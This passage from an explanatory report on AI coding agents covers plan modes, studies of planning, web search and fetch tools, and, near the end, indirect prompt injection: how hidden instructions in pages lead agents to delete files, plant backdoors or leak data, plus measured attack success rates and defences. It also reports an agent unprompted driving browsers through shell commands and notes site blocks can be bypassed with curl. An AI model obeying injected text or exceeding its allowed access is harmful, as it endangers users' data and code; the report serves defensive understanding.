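Another design removes the tools for editing files and running commands. In plan mode, the coding assistant Continue gives the model only tools for reading and searching files, viewing diffs and fetching web pages, plus any MCP tools. Because the model can't run commands, it can't run the test suite or reproduce a bug while planning. Pi can also be started with read-only tools, but it comes with a warning that users won't be happy with them, because Zechner considers commands so important to planning.

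Continue's read-only mode also has a gap. It leaves all MCP tools available, so an agent connected to a company's issue tracker might still be able to change an issue. Gemini CLI allows only read-only MCP tools during planning.

Bui's OpenDev originally switched the main agent into a planning mode, with four tools for entering the mode, leaving it, creating a plan and editing the plan. The agent sometimes failed to leave the mode and had no write access until the user intervened. Bui replaced the switch with a sub-agent, the Planner, which has only read-only tools. The main agent starts the Planner when the user types `/plan` or when the request contains signs of planning, such as the word "design".

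The Planner explores the code, weighs the risks and writes a plan file with seven parts: the goal, the context, files to modify, new files, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. It returns the file's path to the main agent, which calls a tool to show the plan to the user. If the user asks for changes, the main agent can start the Planner again with that feedback. It can also start the Planner again later, for example if a failing test reveals a deeper problem.

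This removes the risk of getting stuck, since the main agent never changes mode. The Planner can also run alongside other sub-agents. But the main agent keeps its editing tools throughout, so the guarantee covers only the Planner, and the main agent must still choose to wait for the plan.

| Design | Editing the project while planning | Shell commands while planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Tools available, but the prompt forbids edits | The prompt forbids commands that change anything |
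| Claude Code, late 2026 | Blocked until the user approves the plan, unless bypass mode is available | Reviewed by the classifier or the user, unless bypass mode is available |
| xAI's agent, July 2026 | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Usual permission rules |
| Continue | No editing tools | No terminal |
| OpenDev's Planner | No editing tools | Read-only tools only |

### Questions and editable plans

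Plan modes also differ in how much the user can shape the plan. Cursor's version researches the code, asks questions and writes a Markdown file with file paths and code references. According to Smith's *Introducing Plan Mode*, users can edit this file directly, including its to-do items, and save it in the repository. Cursor also suggests plan mode when a user describes a complex task.

In VS Code, GitHub's plan mode checks that the plan covers the user's requirements before coding starts. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) added plan mode to its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, where it had been one of the most requested features. The CLI version has a tool for asking the user questions and a panel for reviewing the plan.

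Google made plan mode available in Gemini CLI on 11 March 2026 and turned it on by default. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) justifies a similar question tool on the grounds that the agent would otherwise have to guess what the user wants. In plan mode, the agent can edit only its own plan files, and Gemini CLI uses models with stronger reasoning. Users who prefer their own method can turn the feature off, which also removes the tools for entering and leaving it.

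Claude Code's approval screen now offers similar control. The user can accept the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, accept it but approve each edit, or send it back with comments. Pressing Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor. In 2025, Ronacher complained that Claude Code hid the plan file in a folder.

### A plan for the running example

For the change to `get_user`, an agent might write this:

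```markdown
# Rename get_user to fetch_user and add a timeout

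## Files
- db.py: the function
- api.py: the import and two calls
- jobs.py: the import and one call
- tests/test_db.py: the import and one call

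## Steps
1. Change the definition to fetch_user(id, timeout) and
   pass timeout to the database.
2. Update the imports and calls in api.py and jobs.py.
   Every caller passes 5.
3. Update the test.

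## Checks
- Run the test suite.
- Search every folder for get_user and expect no matches,
  because no test covers jobs.py.
```

The user can correct the plan at this stage. If the agent had searched only the top folder, as it did in the eight-call run, the plan would omit `tests/test_db.py`, and someone who knows the project might notice. The user might also question a design choice. If the definition were `fetch_user(id, timeout=5)`, for example, callers wouldn't have to pass a number. Changing that in the plan takes a moment, but after the edits the agent would have to revisit every call.

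However, this plan is about twice as long as the change, which touches eight or nine lines, so reading the diff would be quicker. xAI advises users to skip plan mode for renames, obvious bug fixes and other changes with only one sensible approach, and to use it for unclear requirements or large restructurings. The new argument makes this example slightly more than a rename, but a short question about the default value would probably be enough.

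### Plans that developers keep

Some developers commit their plans to the repository along with the code. *Write and checkout the plan* (2026) argues that other teams can reuse the plans, that agents can learn from past decisions, and that an agent reviewing the code can compare it with the plan. A course from Anthropic suggests measuring how often the final change still matches the committed plan.

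Few public projects seem to commit plan files to their repositories. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 for Markdown files in the plan folders of Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It found 85 plans in 10 repositories. One Salesforce repository, `salesforcedx-vscode`, contained 66 of them, and a single developer contributed 64 of those.

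The plans averaged 178 lines and ranged from 14 to 901. Of the 85 plan files, 54 included implementation steps, 46 listed the files or locations to change, and 40 included tests or other checks. One plan described moving a WordPress plugin's automated tests from one service to another. It listed the configuration files involved and required the new tests to work before anyone switched off the old ones.

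The most common purpose was refactoring or migration, with 20 plans, followed by testing and new features with 12 each. None of the plans dealt mainly with clarifying requirements or exploring designs, although toolmakers promote plan mode for both. Such discussion may happen in the conversation before the agent writes the plan file. Developers may also be less likely to commit a plan for work that never went ahead.

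Of the 85 plan files, 78 were committed once and never revised. Abubakar and colleagues recommend that every plan include steps, files and checks. They base this on how often those parts appeared, and didn't measure whether plans with all three led to better code.

The study also can't show how many developers use plan mode. It missed plans in general folders such as `docs/` and any kept on a developer's own computer, where Claude Code normally stores them. One person was responsible for most of the files, so the numbers partly reflect that person's habits.

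### Does planning need its own mode?

Users who like plan mode value the chance to catch a wrong approach before it becomes code. The forum post *Boosting Productivity with Cursor's New "Plan" Mode* estimates that the mode at least doubled the poster's efficiency and solved about 80% of the problems caused by vague or over-literal readings of requests, though this is one person's impression of a new feature. UCSB Library's lesson *Planning* also recommends plan mode because it lets people resolve ambiguities and redirect "overeager agents" before any files change.

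Tane (2026), who had used Claude Code for about nine months, never lets it write code until Tane has approved a written plan. Tane says this rule reduces wasted effort and gives more control over the design. But Tane contrasts this approach with how most people work, including those who sometimes use plan mode, so Tane's account supports reviewing plans more than it supports having a separate mode.

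Claude Code users reject plans far more often than ordinary permission prompts, which suggests that they use the review step. A rejected plan may have needed only a small correction, though, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many wrong approaches users stopped.

Ronacher and Zechner also plan before they code, but in ordinary conversation and files. Ronacher has the agent ask questions, answers them in a text editor and revises the resulting document with the agent. Compared with this, Claude Code's plan mode added a structured prompt, some reminders and an approval screen. Ronacher thought a saved command could reproduce most of the prompt, though not the approval screen, and saw little reason to switch modes for something a person can just ask for.

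Zechner objects that Claude Code often gave the research to a sub-agent, so he couldn't see which files it had read and which it had missed. In the running example, if the plan left out `jobs.py`, a user might not be able to tell whether the file needed no changes or the agent had never looked at it. Pi therefore keeps the research in the main conversation, and users who need a lasting plan can have the agent write it to `PLAN.md`.

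The makers of the coding agent Amp came to a similar view, and Ronacher reported in December 2025 that they were removing its plan mode. A release note from April 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes*, suggests asking the agent to compare two approaches and adding "Do not edit files yet." The user then picks one and starts fresh. Amp's *The Coding Agent Is Dead* argues more broadly that the newest models barely need instructions on how to act as coding agents.

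Asking an agent to plan first works only if the model follows the request. Google's code editor Antigravity lost its visible plan mode button, and in the forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?* one user complained that such requests didn't always work. Another user, who already wrote detailed plans, wanted to stop the agent from sometimes making its own. An enforced mode gives both users a predictable way to turn planning on or off. The mode matters less to someone working on a clean Git branch, who can undo an early edit in seconds.

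In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving 10 to 15 job candidates the same kind of task, building a small web application with whatever AI tools they liked. The candidates who spent longer planning ended up with longer and more complex implementations. Kellogg suspects that the person and the model encourage each other to add technology, especially when the model knows little about the intended users. Kellogg recommends explaining the setting first, including who will use the program and how reliable it must be.

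The post gives no figures, and candidates who planned for longer may have had more ambitious ideas or less experience. Kellogg also says that this isn't specific to plan mode, so a long planning conversation in Pi could have the same problem.

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, has doubted that plan mode would last. On the podcast The Light Cone in February 2026, he was asked whether the model might soon work things out without such explicit prompting, and answered "Maybe in a month." According to Traces' *Summary* of the episode, Cherny still used plan mode in about 80% of sessions but expected models to learn to start planning by themselves. The mode still existed nine months later, when Anthropic's release notes of 9 November 2026 included a change to how plan mode's exit tool returns a plan.

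## Does planning first improve the result?

Three experiments from 2026 each measured the effect of a different kind of planning on coding agents. Liu and colleagues studied a workflow in the system prompt, Fan and colleagues a to-do list that the agent updates as it works, and Thangarajah and colleagues a plan that a model writes before the work starts. Nobody read or corrected the plans in these experiments, so they can't directly show whether plan mode helps a programmer who does.

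### A workflow in the system prompt

SWE-agent's system prompt contains a four-phase workflow in which the model should navigate to the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and run tests to validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) compared this workflow with seven variations. One had no workflow, one left out reproduction, and one left out validation. Two others each added a phase, either running the project's existing tests at the start and end or summarising the changes. One put the patch before the reproduction test, and the last repeated the standard workflow every five steps as a reminder.

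The researchers ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro. They ran the standard workflow three times and each variation once, producing 21,120 trajectories.

To measure whether an agent followed the workflow, they labelled each action with a phase and calculated three numbers:

- **Coverage** is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
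- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory combined. It falls below 1 if the agent does something outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests.

The compliance score is their geometric mean:

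compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that only navigates and patches covers two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Its order is also 0.5, because the two phases are in the right order but are only two of four. It does nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases but writes the reproduction test before opening any files scores 0.91.

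A low score doesn't have to mean bad work. The eight-call run that renamed `get_user` would score about 0.58 because it ran the existing test suite, a step the standard workflow doesn't mention, and wrote no new tests, although a rename has no bug to reproduce. Compliance was significantly higher on solved tasks than on unsolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the workflow more closely on hard ones, so its unsolved tasks had slightly higher scores.

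Removing the workflow lowered the success rate of all four models. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still followed most of the workflow, presumably because they had learned it in training. Without it, the two DeepSeek models mostly navigated, patched and stopped. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, although it had followed the workflow least closely when given one.

Each model also solved 11 to 34 tasks only when it had no workflow. Much of this was chance, and 4 to 16 such tasks per model remained after Liu and colleagues excluded tasks with unstable results. In the cases they inspected, the standard workflow led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the workflow, the model skipped the test and submitted a correct patch. The researchers suspect it may have memorized some of these fixes during training.

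One study concludes that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Part of the reason seems to be that a model treats a missing phase as an instruction to skip it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no workflow than with one that left out only that phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the validation phase, because it no longer caught and repaired its bad patches.

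The size of the harm is harder to judge for DeepSeek-R1. When the workflow left out reproduction, it wrote tool calls as ordinary text in 349 tasks, and the harness couldn't run them. This also happened in 413 tasks when the workflow merely asked for a summary at the end. The model seems to have been sensitive to any change in the prompt, so its results are weak evidence of which phases matter.

Extra instructions weren't always useful either. When the workflow began with a run of the existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks, probably because the long output led it to try to fix the test environment. Moving the patch before the reproduction test made almost no difference. Of the tasks with stable results, the model solved 38.3% in the standard order and 38.0% in the new one.

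Reminding the agent of the workflow every five steps raised success for all four models. As a run grows, file contents and error messages accumulate after the system prompt, and a model may give the early instructions less weight. The reminders put the workflow back near the end of the prompt. They clearly increased compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so they may have helped the other models in ways the compliance score doesn't measure, such as keeping the agent from exploring unrelated folders.

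### A to-do list that the agent keeps

Fan and colleagues tested planning in the same harness they used to compare tools and compaction methods. With planning on, the harness prompts the model for a list of steps at the start, gives it a tool for updating the list, and adds the current list to every later model call. With planning off, the harness omits the list, the tool and the planning instructions. The costs in the table are averages per task.

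| Model | Benchmark | Success without list | Success with list | Cost without list | Cost with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
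| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

Of the eight differences in success, only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. The two strongest models did slightly worse with the list on both benchmarks, but their drops on SWE-bench Verified were only ten and two tasks out of 500.

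The trajectories explain the smallest model's gain. Without a list, its median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With a list, the median was 40 turns, and only 27.8% of runs ended without an edit. The list seems to have kept the model working long enough to attempt a fix. The longer runs cost more than four times as much, but still only nine cents per task.

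The list of steps had a different effect on the strongest models because they rarely gave up early. On SWE-bench Verified, the median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, which cut costs by 30% and 32%. Most of the eliminated turns were checks after the edit. Cim and colleagues found that agents spent much of their time on such checks once the code was already correct. The list may help the model tell when the work is complete.

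The to-do list didn't raise the middle model's success rate on either benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of its runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%, and its average cost rose too. On Terminal-Bench, it solved as many tasks as it did without the list and cost about a quarter less, because the list shortened its longest runs. The success rates of all but the smallest model give some support to Zechner's complaint that to-do tools confuse models more than they help, but the strongest models' lower costs are a good reason to keep the list.

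### A plan written before the work starts

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) uses a design closer to plan mode. In one turn, a model explores the repository and writes a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code. In the next, a model carries out the plan. The researchers ran open models inside Claude Code by redirecting its requests, and tested them on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

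In the first experiment, two models that other developers had trained for coding wrote their own plans. With a plan, one model's success rate in Claude Code rose from 46.0% to 48.4% and the other's from 50.8% to 52.8%. In the open-source harness OpenCode, they rose from 35.8% to 38.0% and from 26.2% to 28.0%. Each gain is only nine to twelve tasks, and any one of them could be due to chance, but success rates rose in all four comparisons.

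The main experiment varied the source of the plan and always used the same coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model running in Claude Code.

| Who wrote the plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The range for Opus comes from two settings, one that let Claude Code pass some of the planning work to other models and one that didn't. With a plan from a model 16 times its size, the small coding model scored only one point higher than with its own plan. With a plan from Sonnet, it scored almost ten points higher than with its own plan and 15 points higher than with no plan. Sonnet's plans worked better than those of Opus, the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have written its plans for a reader that could reason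 better than the small model, though a difference of 9 to 18 tasks might also be luck.

The 15 points measure more than planning. The planner had up to 500 turns to explore the repository, and the coding model then had 100 turns of its own. By the time Sonnet wrote its eight steps, it had probably located the bug and worked out the fix, so the small model received much of a stronger model's solution, which it still couldn't always apply. According to *SWE-ABS*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of these tasks by itself. The harness was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using a strong model to plan and a small one to edit saves money but leaves many tasks unsolved.

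Models can also learn to plan through training. Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in which another model had first planned and then coded. Afterwards it solved 52.8% of the tasks without a planning turn, up from 42.8%, and 55.8% with one. It also improved in two harnesses it had not seen in training. This fits Boris Cherny's expectation that models will learn to plan by themselves. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on successful runs without a planning phase, so some of the gain may come from learning from successful runs rather than from planning.

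### Plans that a person reviews

The experiments above couldn't show plan mode's main claimed benefit, that a person can correct the agent early. Their tasks came with written issues, and OpenAI had removed the most underspecified ones when it made SWE-bench Verified. No published experiment appears to have had programmers do the same coding work with and without a plan to approve, though two studies from 2026 come close.

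In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) gave 16 developers two feature requests for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager none of them had worked on. The requests were for a way to recover deleted bookmarks and for lists that users could order by hand. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. For the other they used Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, which displays the plan's assumptions, decisions and checks as separate items the developer can comment on, edit or reject. Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without further help and also built the features 16 times with no plan.

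All 48 versions passed every test of the requested features. The tests were too easy to show whether human review made a difference. They didn't cover the user interface, for instance, and one plan-mode version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code, without making the planned web and mobile changes.

The tests also didn't score what the developers had added to the plans. One developer asked for deleted bookmarks to disappear after 30 days and for the page to show how many days were left, and the agent built both. An agent without a plan would have had to guess these requirements. A better measure is how often agents did what the developers asked. They followed 11 of 18 requests with ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. The two sets of requests differed, and Waypoint also changed how the agent wrote and carried out the plan, so these results don't show how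 much its way of displaying plans helped.

Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Agents also tend to leave these parts out of their plans. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents establish before coding with a reference list. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. In the plan for the running example, the agent would be most likely to skip the final search for `get_user`, so the programmer should probably confirm afterwards that it ran.

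Reviewing a plan helps only if people read it. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who use coding agents. Six said they skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had approved plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. One estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Liu and colleagues found that a flawed plan can be worse than none, so approving one unread is risky.

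Waypoint made developers more willing to let the agent proceed, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The review stage also took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2 in ordinary plan mode.

The second study, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), did compare the same people with and without a plan mode, but for spreadsheets. In it, 24 people each completed two open-ended tasks, such as making a personal budget, with an agent in Microsoft Excel. In one task the agent asked questions and proposed a plan first, and in the other it started work at once.

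The finished spreadsheets had similar contents with and without planning, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Planning first took slightly longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8), but people preferred it, and the agent wrote about a third fewer tokens because there was less to redo. With planning, people stated 14% of their preferences after the agent had started editing, compared with 41% without it. The agent's questions account for most of that difference. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan.

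The study comes from Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. It recorded what the spreadsheets contained but did not grade their quality. A budget is also easy to redo. In a large software project, where a wrong early choice can affect dozens of files, asking questions early might save much more work.

### Vague requests

If questions matter more than the plan document, agents should be good at asking them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests this with 100 tasks based on freelance jobs from Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client until it is ready to build, and then writes the software without further contact. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks, and the weakest did so in 39%.

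Li and colleagues also gave each model a separate quiz on what the client wanted. Models that did better on the quiz completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89, though stronger models would probably do better at both even if asking questions didn't help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz and still failed a third of the tasks, so understanding the requirements well doesn't guarantee working software.

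A person reviewing a plan also has to recognise a bad idea in it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using Copilot's agent mode for a data-science exercise from a hiring process. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without intervention, the agent invented these records from some of the same variables it then used for the predictions, so its accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

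Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 made this mistake. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the exercise but were more likely to hand in invalid work. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they finished less of it. The study didn't test plan mode. A plan would probably have listed the step that invented the data, but a reviewer who didn't know why that was wrong would have had little reason to object.

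Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question in their area. They propose checking whether changes with a plan merge faster and are reverted less often than changes without one, using the Salesforce repository that contains most of the plans they found. The comparison would have to account for the author and size of each change, which would be hard because one developer wrote almost all of those plans.

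## What does web access add, and what does it put at risk?

Libraries keep changing after a model's training data ends, and an agent with web access can look up what has changed. In *61 posts tagged “codex”*, Willison gives an example from 2026 in which the prompt told Codex to "research first" and then make two performance charts with the new profiler in Python 3.15.

In the `get_user` example, suppose the project has just moved to a new version of its database library, which measures timeouts in milliseconds instead of seconds. A model trained only on the old version would have every caller pass 5 as the timeout, and each lookup would time out after 5 milliseconds. A test against a fast local database might still pass. The library's current documentation would show the mistake.

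### Searching, fetching and driving a browser

A search tool takes a query and returns a list of results. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the list contains only titles and URLs, so the model needs another tool to read a page. The model can limit a search to certain sites or exclude some. A terminal session allows 200 search calls, and this allowance refills at about 100 an hour.

A fetch tool opens a page whose address the model already has, from the user or from a search. It works well for documentation, but to find out how a web page behaves when someone clicks on it, the agent has to control a browser.

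Agents sometimes operate a browser without a browser tool. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and asking it to look for the cause in the project's dependencies. A few minutes later, the agent had opened Firefox and gone to the faulty dialog. It then tried Safari. Willison had not asked for browser automation and had assumed it was impossible in that setup. The agent used ordinary shell commands for at least part of this.

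An MCP server for a library's documentation could also return the passage about timeouts for the exact version the project uses. Claude Code's users can't change its built-in search service, but they can add an MCP server that offers a different one.

### What happens to a fetched page

A web page contains menus, styling and scripts as well as text, and it may be too long for the context window. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how Claude Code handled this in October 2025:

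1. It downloaded the page, up to about 10 MB. If the address redirected to a different site, the model had to make a new call to go there.
2. It converted the page's HTML code to Markdown.
3. It cut the result to 100 KB of text.
4. It sent the text and the main model's question to a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with instructions to answer concisely from the page alone and to quote no more than 125 characters from it.
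5. It gave the answer to the main model.

In the example, the main model might receive only "Since version 4, `timeout` is in milliseconds." At four characters per token, 100 KB of text is about 25,000 tokens. If the full text had stayed in the history while the agent made 40 more calls, the harness would have sent about a million extra tokens.

Claude Code still works this way for most pages. In many sessions, a sub-agent named `web-fetch` now reads the page, by default on a Haiku model. The main model receives only the answer to its question. If that question is only about units, the answer would leave out that the new version retries a failed query three times, even if this is on the same page.

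Space can also run out before the useful text begins. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports that styling code used up all the space for a page in Claude Code. The separate fetch tool in Anthropic's API did better. Claude estimated that menus and similar material made up the first 60% to 65% of one short page, but the documentation after them was complete. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a newer version of the API tool that lets Claude write code to filter a page before it reaches the context window.

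### Search settings in Codex and Claude Code

Codex controls web search separately from the network access of its shell commands. Search is on by default for tasks on the user's own computer, even though commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists three search modes, and *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a fourth, `indexed`, which OpenAI added on 22 June.

| Mode | Where the results come from | Live pages the agent can open |
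|---|---|---|
| `cached` (default) | An index that OpenAI maintains | None |
| `indexed` | The live web | Those that OpenAI's server approves |
| `live` | The live web | Any |
| `disabled` | No search | None through the search tool |

The cached mode makes the agent less likely to read a page that an attacker has just changed, but its index may not cover a library's latest release, and recent changes are a main reason to search. The indexed mode is a compromise that returns current search results, though even a short extract from a page can contain hostile text.

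If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live by default, so the agent is most exposed to hostile pages when there is no sandbox to contain the damage. OpenAI (2026) allows its own staff only cached search. In its Agents API, which developers use to build their own agents, search is off until the developer adds it and then live by default, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

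Claude Code relies more on checking each request. In auto mode, the classifier reviews every fetch and can block it, usually without asking the user. In Manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks the user, who can approve a whole site for future requests. That approval normally also lets shell commands inside the sandbox reach the site. Blocking a site in the fetch tool doesn't stop an agent with a shell from downloading the page outside the sandbox with a command such as `curl`.

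### Why benchmarks switch search off

Fan and colleagues left web search out of the harness they used to compare tools, planning and compaction. SWE-bench tasks come from public GitHub issues, so a search could find the pull request with the accepted fix. They cite a 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues for this risk. They kept a fetch tool, which is less likely to leak the fix because the model has to know the page's address.

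Switching off search makes the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work. A programmer whose bug already has a published fix would want the agent to find it, as long as the licence allows its use. Fan and colleagues' results therefore don't show what search adds. A fair test would need tasks that have no published solution and depend on libraries with good online documentation. Switching off search also doesn't stop the model from using solutions it has memorised. In November 2026 Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported removing 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original fix from its training.

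### How prompt injection works

When an agent reads the web, text written by strangers goes into its prompt. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. The model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to treat them differently, but it can still make mistakes.

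This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. Turning off web access doesn't remove the risk. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that hostile instructions can also be in a GitHub issue or the README of a library the project uses.

In a chat without tools, a successful injection produces a bad answer, which a person can still ignore. An agent can carry out the injected instructions itself. *SkillShield* (2026) lists deleting files, gaining extra privileges and installing a backdoor among the possible results. The injected text also stays in the history, so the model receives it again at every later step until compaction removes it.

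An agent can be used to steal data when it reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. In its 2025 documentation for its fetch tool, Anthropic warned against using the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data together. According to Anthropic, browser use is especially risky because any page, advertisement or script may contain instructions, and the agent can take many different actions in response, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

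### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure the risk by planting instructions where an agent will read them and counting how often it obeys. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which collected 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal assistants and chose places in them where an outsider could realistically have added text. Each run had an attack goal that the agent could achieve in one turn, such as a single harmful action. An automated attacker wrote the text, the model under test continued the run from that point, and the attack succeeded if the model achieved the goal.

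That design has two weaknesses. A model may behave oddly when it continues a run that another model started. The attacker had also trained against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest test, a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, in coding and other tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met the contest's conditions for concealing it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. A model's resistance depended more on its family and training than on its general ability.

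Two academic benchmarks from October 2026 found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models. On average, the attack succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs according to a model acting as judge, and in 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested complete products with 30 attack cases each. The attacks succeeded in seven cases (23.3%) with Codex and five (16.7%) with Claude Code, too small a difference to rank them.

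Developers report lower rates for their own models:

- OpenAI's August 2026 tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, found that indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time against its three GPT-5.6 models. When the attack came directly from the user, the rate for one of those models, Sol, was about 0.05%.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a Gray Swan test in which attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.
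- In coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) took these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

The number of attempts has a large effect on these figures. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

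1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87%. Real attempts aren't independent. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without extra safeguards, reported by VentureBeat, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would lead to about 95% after only 15 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Safeguards reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model worked. Opus 4.8's worse result in the later coding test probably means that the test was harder, not that the newer model was weaker.

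These percentages don't measure a programmer's chance of suffering an attack, since most pages contain no hostile instructions. But an attacker can put the same text where thousands of agents will read it, so even a 0.5% success rate could produce many victims.

### How toolmakers limit the damage

The security firm PromptArmor, in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, divides the defences into limits on what the agent reads and limits on what it can do if hijacked.

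Cached search and lists of approved sites limit what a coding agent reads from the web. Claude Code also uses a separate small model to read web pages, so most of a page never reaches the model that can edit files. But a hostile page can manipulate the small model too, and its answer may repeat hostile text from the page. OpenAI tells users to treat even cached results as untrusted.

Limits on actions help when the model has already been fooled. A Codex user who turns on network access for commands can restrict it to certain sites. A web request can send data out as well as bring a page in, so Anthropic restricted the fetch tool in its API to addresses the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results. Approval prompts are a weaker protection, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

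With cached search and no network access for its commands, the agent changing `get_user` could check how the database library handles timeouts, but it would be hard for it to send the project's secrets anywhere. A hostile page could still lead it to write a security flaw into `db.py`. The sandbox can't contain that flaw once the programmer merges the change and the code runs on the company's servers. OpenAI lists malware and vulnerabilities among the risks of internet access and advises users to review the agent's output and its log.

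### The risks of MCP servers

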